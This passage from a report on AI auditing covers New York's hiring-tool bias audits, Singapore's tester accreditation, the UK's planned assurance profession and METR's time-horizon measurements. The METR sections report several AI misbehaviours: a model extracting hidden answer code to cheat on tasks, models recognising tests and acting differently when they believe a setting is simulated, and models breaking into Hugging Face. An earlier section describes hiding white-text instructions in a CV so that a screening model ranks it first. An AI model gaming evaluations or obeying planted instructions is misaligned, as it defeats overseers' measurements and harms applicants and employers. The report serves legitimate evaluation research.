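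The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix the handling of complaints, consult the city's technologists and ask some employers to demonstrate their tools. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, though the Comptroller had pointed out that the law allows this.

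### What the law achieved

One of the auditors in Groves and colleagues' study called the law "the first pancake", which always turns out badly but has to come before the better ones. This view has some merit. Auditors of hiring software had no formally recognised standards to follow in 2023, so the city would have had little basis for examining the auditors. Strict entry rules might have delayed the audits for years.

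The law created paid work for auditors, and at least 11 had published audits by November 2024. Several used the yearly audit to get clients to document their AI systems and discuss how they used them. Wright and colleagues severely criticize the law, but they think it is most likely to change the industry through this kind of internal reflection. One employer told them that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York. Applicants do not necessarily benefit from that, because human recruiters can be biased too and do not have to publish their impact ratios.

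The law's most underrated feature is that employers must publish the numbers of applicants and selections behind their audit results. Anyone can use these counts to check the selection rates in a New York bias audit, whereas METR could not show readers most of its best evidence about Anthropic. Gerchick and colleagues could find wrong selection rates only because the reports included the counts. They recommend a central public archive because employers sometimes replace an old report with a new one at the same web address, and the old results disappear.

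### The law in late 2026

Local Law 144 remains in force. In September 2026, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* still called it a "first-in-the-nation" law. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the city was developing a more concrete strategy on AI's effects on workers and consumers.

Sam Levine, who came from the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, after the Comptroller's review. By November the department had more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warned businesses to expect "more aggressive and sophisticated" enforcement. The department also enforces many other consumer and labour laws, so its new investigators will have to divide their time between hiring software and other work. The department promised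 the Comptroller that it would improve how it handles complaints and reviews audits, but none of the promised changes would set qualifications for auditors.

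## Training AI testers: Singapore's pilot and the UK's planned profession

New York City required bias audits without requiring the auditors to be competent, and some auditors filled in applicants' scores at random. Singapore and the United Kingdom have tried to improve the testers. Singapore paired testing firms with organisations that had working AI applications, published what they learned, and began to accredit firms in October 2026. The UK plans to create an AI assurance profession with qualifications for individuals.

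### What a tester has to be able to do

Much of the work is statistics and experiment design. To check the CV tool for sex bias, a tester might submit each application twice, changing only the first name, and judge whether the scores differ by more than they normally vary between runs. Choosing the cases also takes skill. The UK government's *Resaro's Bias Audit* describes how Resaro, a testing firm, checked a tool that writes testimonials. Nobody was using the tool yet, so Resaro had no real requests to sample and had to write prompts covering the expected uses.

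A tester needs enough machine-learning engineering skill to connect to the tool, run it thousands of times and record the exact version and settings. Otherwise the tester may blame the tool for a fault in the test, such as the misnamed file in the government institutes' joint tests. Adversarial testing also requires anticipating how people might manipulate the tool. For example, a job applicant could use white text to hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to rank it first.

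Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models?* explains that a model can do well on standard benchmarks and still fail once a company combines it with its own data and safeguards. Testers therefore need to know the sector. They also have to know which groups the law protects and which standards apply, and to write a report that a hospital manager can act on and that states what they did not test.

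Few people can do everything that testing AI systems requires. The UK government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to find out which skills AI auditors need. They found that auditors in every role need to understand risks and how to reduce them, legal and ethical compliance, and the sector they work in. Auditors also have to judge a system's wider effects on society.

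Beyond that, people who audit a company's governance rely more on leadership, strategy and other soft skills, while technical assessors need a deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. For the CV tool, a governance auditor might ask who approved the latest version and what evidence that person saw. A technical assessor would run the new version and measure what had changed. If a single certificate covered both jobs, the hospital could learn little from it about whether its holder could do either.

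Firms mostly train their auditors in house, because outside courses are expensive and few teach practical skills. *Where will AI assurance skills come from?*, published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, quotes one speaker as saying, "There's no university course for this." In-house training lets new staff learn from real work, but they also learn the firm's mistakes, and clients cannot easily compare one firm's training with another's.

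### Singapore pairs testers with real applications

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out how specialists test applications built on generative AI. The Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 organisations, each with one application, and 16 testing firms. Two of the applications had two testers each, and one of the firms only gave advice. Some organisations found their own tester, and the Foundation matched the others with one.

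The pilot required testers to examine the whole application, including the parts around the language model, and barred them from testing applications they had built or deployed. It excluded prototypes and paperwork reviews. The applications included a bank's email writer, a coding assistant, an airport chatbot and a tool for screening job candidates. For the screening tool, the testing firm Fairly calculated impact ratios by sex and race, the same measure that New York requires.

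Many of the pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total on the work, over two to four weeks. The Foundation and IMDA did not ask to see the test results, which probably made it easier to recruit companies. But without those results, the pilot provides evidence only about how testers work, not about whether their findings were correct.

### Testing a hospital's report summariser

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had built an application that summarises reports on colonoscopies and the tissue samples taken during them. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and uses US medical guidelines to recommend when the patient's next examination should be. The hospital already scored the summaries with an open-source metric but did not know how far to trust the score. Such metrics may give every claim in a report equal weight, yet a summary that leaves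 out the number of polyps may be useless even if everything else is correct.

The consulting company SoftServe designed a more specific test, which AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes. The hospital's staff and medical experts first worked out the correct facts and recommendation for about 100 anonymised past reports. SoftServe then wrote ordinary computer scripts, with no AI judge, to make four checks:

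1. Do the eight facts match the experts' facts?
2. Does the recommendation match the experts' recommendation?
3. Are the facts consistent with each other? If the application finds no adenomas (growths that can become cancerous), it should not give a size for the largest one.
4. Does the recommendation follow from the guidelines?

SoftServe also planned to check the experts' answers for consistency but did not during the pilot. Without that check, an expert's mistake would have led the scripts to mark a correct summary as wrong.

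The scores are confidential, but SoftServe disclosed that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Different findings can lead to the same advice, so one error does not always change it. A test of the recommendation alone would have counted these cases as successes, although the same error could lead to wrong advice for another patient. The work also showed that SoftServe's scripts did not cover some unusual cases.

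The test took the two teams about 30 hours, and the computing cost very little. Its main limitation was the sample size. If the application had given the right recommendation for 95 of 100 reports, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy would be about 89% to 98%. For 950 of 1,000, it would be about 93% to 96%. SoftServe suggested that 1,000 examples might be needed to predict accuracy in real use, but busy medical experts would have to label them all.

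### What the testers found hard

Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris said of the pilot, "Running some tests and computing some numbers, that is the easy part." The hard part was knowing which tests to run and what the results meant. Most of the applications produced free text, which rarely has a single correct version. Even a standard metric such as "faithfulness" can mean either that the source supports everything in a summary or only that the source does not contradict it. A summary with a plausible invented detail would fail under the first meaning but could pass under the second.

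Participants had the most trouble with test data, and in 13 of the 17 cases they had difficulty finding or making suitable data. Historical records were scarce, and privacy rules restricted some of those that existed. Resaro tested an assistant for investigating money laundering by taking 100 typical queries and introducing missing values, wrong numbers and logical errors. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) reports that creating and checking these test cases took a lot of manual work and a thorough understanding of how the application organised its data.

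People could not read every answer, so most testers had a language model judge some of them. Model judges and human reviewers were each used in 13 or 14 of the 17 tests, but AI Verify Foundation's table and text disagree about which number applies to which. According to the Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), the two airport testers concluded that model judges had to match human expectations before anyone could test at scale.

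A simple calculation shows why. Let b be the true share of bad answers, m the share of bad answers that the judge misses, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The judge will then report a failure rate of

b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f.

Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are bad, and that a model judge misses 30% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It will report a failure rate of 11.5%, which is close to the true rate. If the company then cuts the true rate to 2%, the judge will report 6.3%. The company has eliminated four-fifths of the bad answers, but the reported rate has fallen by less than half. A tester who has people mark a sample of the answers can estimate both of the judge's error rates and correct the result. In the pilot, most of the testers who used model judges also compared the judges' marks extensively with human marks.

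Some testers may also need more training in basic statistics. In an essay in the AI Verify Foundation's report, the co-founder of one testing firm wrote that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, requires about 10,000 prompts. The chance of seeing the failure at least once in n independent prompts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is only 63% for 10,000 prompts. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts. The essay used the figure to argue that testers should target unusual cases instead of relying on brute force, and the correct number strengthens that argument. But a client who relied on the essay's figure and paid for 10,000 prompts would have a 37% chance of missing the failure.

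### From the pilot to accredited firms

Participants asked for more training, common standards, easier access to testing tools and a way to accredit testers. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, one of their aims was for two testers who examined the same system to get the same outcome. The pilot could not show how close testers were to achieving this. The airport chatbot had two testers, but they used different methods to look for different kinds of failure.

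IMDA published a draft testing guide alongside the pilot's findings. In January 2026 it released its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which covers five risks and advises on how much testing to do and what score is good enough. A second kit, for AI agents, followed in October. Testers using it check which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it respected its permissions, as well as whether it reached the right result, according to Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, based on this work.

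The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. A company that wants its application tested meets possible testers, chooses one after commercial discussions, and has three months to complete the work and write a case study, which the Foundation publishes (AI Verify Foundation, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*). By May 2026 the programme had covered 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis and doses.

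The case studies are good teaching material because a new tester can see why others chose a particular method. But they are a poor guide to how reliable AI applications are in general, since companies volunteer and can pick an application they expect to do well.

On 14 October 2026, the Foundation accredited its first five testing firms, all of which had taken part in the pilot: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. According to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the Foundation had argued that companies struggled to find capable testers because nobody had clearly defined what a qualified AI testing firm was.

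The scheme checks each testing service a firm claims to offer against guidance such as the starter kit. It also examines the firm's track record, finances and capacity to do the work. IMDA's chief executive stressed that accreditation covers specific skills, not every type of AI system (AsiaOne, *No single safeguard is sufficient*, 2026). Applying is free, but a firm must renew its accreditation after 12 months, when the Foundation can use updated criteria. Annual renewal is sensible because a year-old test may already be too easy.

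The scheme has weaknesses. The criteria in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, written before the launch, do not mention conflicts of interest, although clients choose and pay the testing firms. They also require firms to commit to doing business in Singapore, which has no bearing on competence. The Foundation wants to build up the industry and may introduce accredited firms to customers, so it has some reason to be lenient when accrediting them. It is not Singapore's national accreditation body, and its approval differs from the laboratory accreditation that some European testing companies hold.

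With only five firms, the Foundation could cheaply provide the evidence the pilot lacked. It could plant faults in an application, have all five firms test it, and publish how many faults each one found.

### Why the UK chose to certify people

The UK's starting point was economic. In its September 2025 roadmap, the government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which employed about 12,500 people and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The government thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to adopting AI come down. That would take growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. If output per worker stayed the same, the industry would need roughly 230,000 people, and firms already struggle to hire enough.

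The quality of what these companies sell is unclear. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum study which suggests that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The government considered three ways to raise standards:

| Route | What it would check | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's skills and knowledge | Firms can show that they employ qualified staff | Needs courses and an agreed scope for the profession |
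| Process certification | One procedure, such as a bias audit | Clients get a more consistent service | Slow, costly and hard to update |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality | Clients can identify credible firms | Few suitable standards exist |

Professional certification usually involves learning something and passing an assessment. Registration assesses the skills and experience a person already has, as in regulated professions such as dentistry.

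The government's case against process certification draws on experience in cybersecurity, where certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average and many firms could not afford it. AI testers also tend to combine several procedures to suit each client, so a certificate for one procedure might cover only a small part of the job. A certificate could also lead people to believe that experts agree on a method when they do not.

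The government saw a similar problem with accreditation, because AI assurance firms offer such different services that it would be hard to write requirements for every kind. It therefore chose to start with individuals rather than firms, and suggested that auditors, whose part of the market is relatively mature, could be the first to get a professional certificate. Its model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a common standard of competence and recognises specialisms within it.

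This order is reasonable if agreed test methods are years away, because someone with a good grounding in statistics and engineering can adapt to new methods. But Singapore was able to start accreditation without requirements that fit the whole industry, because it wrote its own guide to a few common risks and accredits firms for particular services. The UK could do the same for bias audits while it develops the profession.

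Certifying individuals also solves only part of the problem. A qualified auditor can't make a vendor hand over its records, and an employee who writes a harsh report may still need approval from a manager who wants to keep the client. Accreditation can cover the firm's contracts and finances, which a personal qualification cannot.

### The innovation fund and the consortium

The roadmap also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of testing highly capable AI systems, with the first round of applications due to open in spring 2026. An earlier government competition gave four teams a total of just over £500,000 to develop ways of finding and reducing bias, so the new fund is more than 20 times as large. It is still small for such a difficult subject. At the same average grant, it would pay for about 88 projects, but work on the most capable models also needs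 a lot of computing power.

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, leads. It has three tasks for its first year, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026):

- a voluntary code of ethics for people who work in AI assurance
- a framework of skills for different roles
- a map of the information that testers need from their clients.

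techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads the consortium's industry group. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the UK's measurement standards, and AISI are responsible for related work on measurement.

The deadline for all three is mid-2027. BCS's *AI assurance*, written after the launch, still describes the code and the skills framework as tasks for the consortium. The professional certificate is meant to build on them, so it will take longer.

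The map of information needs may be the most useful of the three. Auditors of hiring software in New York lost time arguing with vendors over records. With an agreed list, a hospital could write access for testers into its contract before buying the CV tool. The code of ethics will be only as effective as the penalties for breaking it. A professional body can expel a member, but expulsion is a weak penalty while anyone can sell AI audits without being a member.

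BCS and techUK both have a stake in the outcome. BCS sells memberships and certificates, and before the government adopted the idea, it had called for AI assurance professionals to register. techUK represents companies that sell or buy AI. Both are obvious organisations to involve because they know the work, but neither has much reason to conclude that a new profession is unnecessary or should be hard to enter.

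### What existing certificates examine

Several qualifications are already available, mostly in related fields. The UK government found that certificates in AI assurance existed, but that their quality was hard to judge and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

The best known is probably the AI governance certificate from the IAPP, a professional association that began in data privacy. Its multiple-choice exam covers laws, frameworks and managing AI development and use. Singapore also signed a three-year partnership with the IAPP in July 2026 to expand training in AI governance and data protection, according to Singapore Business Review's *IMDA-IAPP pact expands AI governance training* (2026). ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers a certificate in AI auditing to people who already hold an audit qualification. Its exam is also multiple choice.

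Someone who passes either exam should know what a bias audit is for and which rules apply to it, which is useful for a governance auditor. But candidates do not have to carry out an audit, so the certificate is weak evidence that they could spot random scores in a data set or work out how many prompts a test needs. Data science certificates cover more of the technical skills, though a good data scientist may never have tried to break a system or written a report for a sceptical client.

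A practical exam would be more informative. The examiners could give each candidate a copy of a CV tool with known faults, some incomplete applicant records and a few days to write a report. Marking it would cost far more than marking a multiple-choice paper, and the examiners would have to replace the faults regularly because candidates would tell each other about them. Until such an exam exists, the hospital would learn more from an auditor's past reports than from the auditor's certification.

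### What practitioners want from a profession

For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, evaluation, technical standards or training. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, ran the study jointly. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each a person needs and how to apply it.

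They also disagreed about standards. Some wanted standards because they would clarify what an assurance job should include. Others had found that standards narrowed the work, presumably because a tester who has completed the listed checks has little reason to look for anything else. For example, a checklist written before the break-ins during AI companies' hacking tests could easily have left out the open internet connection.

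The interviewees supported certification but disagreed on who should provide it, and some doubted that it would make practice consistent enough to improve results. Groves and colleagues recommend modular certificates, with specialist tracks added to a common core. This fits the Turing Institute's findings. A technical assessor of hiring tools could take tracks in statistics and employment, and a governance auditor in banking could take others. Examiners could also update the track on AI agents without rewriting the rest.

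Certificates are worth the effort only if someone wants to hire the people who hold them. Groves and colleagues found that practitioners expected both regulation and market demand to drive professionalisation, at a time when the UK and US governments were moving away from new rules. techUK says investors now ask for assurance evidence, insurers take it into account and buyers are starting to put AI governance into contracts. techUK's members would benefit from this demand, but the claim is plausible because insurers lose money when they misjudge risks. Insurers also have a better reason than most clients to want a strict auditor.

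### Does training make auditors better?

The case for a profession depends on trained auditors finding more problems. There is little evidence on this from AI, but Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits in which private auditors checked working conditions in suppliers' factories against a code of conduct. Teams with less training or less experience reported fewer violations.

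This supports the claim, with some reservations. The researchers did not assign training at random, so the better-trained teams may have differed in other ways. A team that reports more violations is not necessarily more accurate, although when a less experienced team reports fewer, the likelier explanation is that it missed some. Training may also help less in AI testing, because experts still disagree about what to look for, whereas a factory auditor has a written code and can see whether a fire exit is locked.

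Besides the effect of training, the same study found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when the team was all male, and when an auditor had visited the factory before. The result on payment agrees with the experiment on Gujarat's pollution auditors. A UK certificate would improve auditors' skills, but the client would still pay the auditor, as under Singapore's accreditation.

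The finding about repeat visits is a problem for AI testing, because one of the main advantages of returning to a company is already knowing its systems. METR has reviewed Anthropic's work many times and has staff inside the company. If familiarity affects AI evaluators as it seems to affect factory auditors, embedded teams should regularly replace some of their members, which is difficult while so few people have the skills.

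## Keeping tests current: METR's time-horizon measurements

Even a well-trained tester gets misleading results from a test that has become too easy for the models. This has happened with METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and publishes much of its data and analysis, so the method's problems are unusually well documented.

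### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has more than 200 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR gets from these tasks to a single figure:

1. Skilled professionals do each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task's length is two hours.
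2. The model attempts each task, usually six times. It works through a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and passes the results back to it. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

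The curve has the form

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t))),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls with each doubling of length. Suppose a model has a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1. An 8-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. For a 1-hour task it is 73%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which for this model would be about 46 minutes.

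A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. The model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. Its chance of success is about even across 2-hour tasks overall, but varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to the code they worked on, so someone who already knew it would probably have been faster.

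### From one hour to the edge of the test

In March 2025, METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The first four estimates below come from METR's January announcement of a revised set of tasks (METR, 2026). The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from an evaluation METR published in June (METR, 2026).

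| Model | Date of estimate | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 56 minutes | 28 to 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, revised tasks | January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
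| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out | June 2026 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | June 2026 | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The intervals widened because the test was becoming saturated. A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly everything in it, so their scores no longer show which is more capable. For a model near the ceiling, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks. METR's January revision increased the set from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 considerably, but in its February progress report, METR (2026) called the new set nearly saturated too. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March that it was "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels" at that range.

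In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so an estimate of 71 or 270 hours mostly reflects the shape of the fitted curve.

Cheating can also make time-horizon estimates unreliable, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR considered none of its three time-horizon estimates for the model robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, but it based this mainly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend,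 and relied little on the time horizon.

METR published its next major revision on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. METR adds in the post's full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The revision added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding.

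### How far to trust the estimates

Part of the uncertainty comes from the figures for how long each task takes a person. METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and relied on estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of tasks across the whole set had no valid human time.

In a research note, METR (2026) calculated that about 80% of individual attempts take a time within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest therefore probably include many whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might reduce those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

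The choice of curve also affects the measured horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The curve no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks, so it could drop more steeply on hard ones.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, question whether equal steps on the time-horizon scale mean equal progress. In their reanalysis, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

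The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's data is therefore reasonable evidence that models are improving quickly, but it is too uncertain to support a decision that depends on whether one model's horizon is 9 hours or 12.

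### What longer tasks cost

METR could raise the ceiling by adding longer tasks, but people would first have to do them so that METR could time them. Having four people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 6,400 hours of skilled work, or more than three person-years, and some attempts would fail and give no completion time. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the existing human times took several researcher-years to collect and are still incomplete.

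Each doubling of the tasks' length also doubles the human hours needed but keeps the test useful for only about four more months, because the best models' horizon on the January tasks had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the horizon would grow almost 50-fold in the two years the EU allowed for writing its standards on high-risk AI, a deadline the standards bodies missed.

METR's *Updates* says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so money is not its main difficulty. It still has to find enough experts and wait for them to finish. Very long tasks are also hard to make realistic, because a month of real work usually involves colleagues, existing code and goals that change along the way. A task that a program can mark leaves most of this out.

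### Leaked answers

A test can lose its value before models reach its ceiling. If the questions or answers get into a model's training data, the model may recall the answers instead of solving the problems. Similarly, a vendor that got hold of a laboratory's 1,000 graded applications could tune its CV tool to them. Models with internet access can also look for answers during the test, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face.

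METR checked for leaks by recalculating horizons without the 15% of its tasks that are public. For most models the result changed by 5% to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all the drop came from five public tasks in machine-learning research. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of METR's public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar problems elsewhere, so METR suspects the drop reflects the small number of tasks rather than a leak.

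That is plausible, but the check could not confirm it or rule it out, because the public and private tasks differed in type as well as in secrecy. To tell the two explanations apart, METR would need private tasks that closely matched the public ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect when they are being tested. This matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations, but detects 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests.

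Recognizing that a setting is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In the hacking exercise that Anthropic built after its 2026 break-ins, the two newest models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. They may have been more willing to cause harm because they believed nobody would suffer.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not a reliable way to check whether it recognises tests. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the test environment. A model might mention tests less often because it fails to recognise them, or because it has learned not to write down that it does.

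Developers can make this problem worse without meaning to. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

### Changes to the tools around a model

A model's score also depends on its scaffold, which testers and developers keep updating. In January 2026 METR switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. It ran five models on the old tasks using both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes under Vivaria to 164 under Inspect, while the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78.

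These differences were well within the confidence intervals, and METR concluded that changing the tasks had mattered more. But a task-by-task comparison showed that o3 and the older GPT-4o did significantly better under Vivaria. A tester who changed the software and the model at the same time could mistake such an effect for a change in ability.

### Ways to renew a test

Keeping tasks private and replacing them regularly is the most direct defence against leaks. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, and it tests open models only through providers that agree not to retain the data. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faults, and many of METR's tasks had them. In January it dropped 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed another 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on. Publishing retired tasks would let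 others check old results without compromising the current test. Each new task also needs its own figure for how long people take to complete it, so even an accredited laboratory with a flexible scope could not switch to new tasks quickly.

Tests built from real work are less artificial. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that led its capabilities index. METR has found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. But having people judge work takes time and money, and their standards may differ between employers.

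Models' time horizons could be much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success. The horizons he extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because his extrapolation relies on scores from a different index and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Even so, an employer should not assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can take over a day and a half of an employee's work.

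METR has also tried measuring how much a model helps people. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design saturates less easily than a pass-or-fail test because a script can keep getting faster. But METR has to recruit new participants for each comparison, and one pilot on one task is weak evidence about other kinds of research.

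METR also used company records to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Records of real use do not run out of difficult tasks, and they are less likely to be distorted by models that behave well only in tests. However, evaluators who use them depend on the company for access and permission to publish. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Publishing the evidence is harder with confidential records than with tasks that METR owns.

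Using AI to help write tests could reduce their cost, but the first results were poor. Newsroom America reported that, in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models may be more helpful with narrower jobs. METR already uses them to flag possible cheating for human review. They could also estimate how long a task would take a person, and testers could compare those estimates with measured times before relying on them.

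Expiry dates stop people from relying on old results, though they don't improve the test itself. New York's bias audits already lapse after a year. That would be too long for a frontier model that gets new tools every few months, so its results should also lapse when the model or scaffold changes. Some proposals for private auditors attach similar conditions to the auditors' conclusions, and METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours has a comparable purpose. But retesting takes time. METR needs at least one or two weeks for each time-horizon evaluation, partly because the test software breaks and people have to review suspicious runs.

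### Comparing results after a test changes

The main objection to renewing a test is that old and new results may no longer be comparable. When METR revised its test in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Someone who compared an old result with a new one could have mistaken the effect of new tasks for faster progress.

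The usual answer is to keep a fixed core of items and run models on both the old and new versions. METR left 102 of its tasks unchanged (45% of the January set) and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It could not re-estimate every model, partly because developers had withdrawn some of them. Testers who expect to revise a test should therefore collect results for the new items while the older models are still available.

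A laboratory that tests the CV tool every year could keep 300 of its 1,000 test applications and replace the other 700. If the latest version of the tool did better on the old applications than on the new ones, either the old ones had leaked or the new ones were harder. To find out which, the laboratory could run a version of the tool that was built before the first test and so could not have learned the old applications. If that version showed the same gap, the new applications would probably be harder.

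A fixed core of tasks will eventually leak or become too easy as well. Testers can replace it gradually, keeping enough tasks in common to link each version to the next. Each link adds some error, so a comparison between models a few months apart will be more reliable than one between GPT-4 and a model from late 2026.

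## Proposals for private auditors: assurance levels and licensed verifiers

Even an up-to-date time horizon from METR measures only what a model can do, not whether its developer guards it properly or keeps its safety promises. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who leads the nonprofit AVERI, and 47 co-authors proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that private auditors check those things too, much as accountants check a company's books. Fathom, another American nonprofit, promotes a rival design in which a public authority licenses private verifiers.

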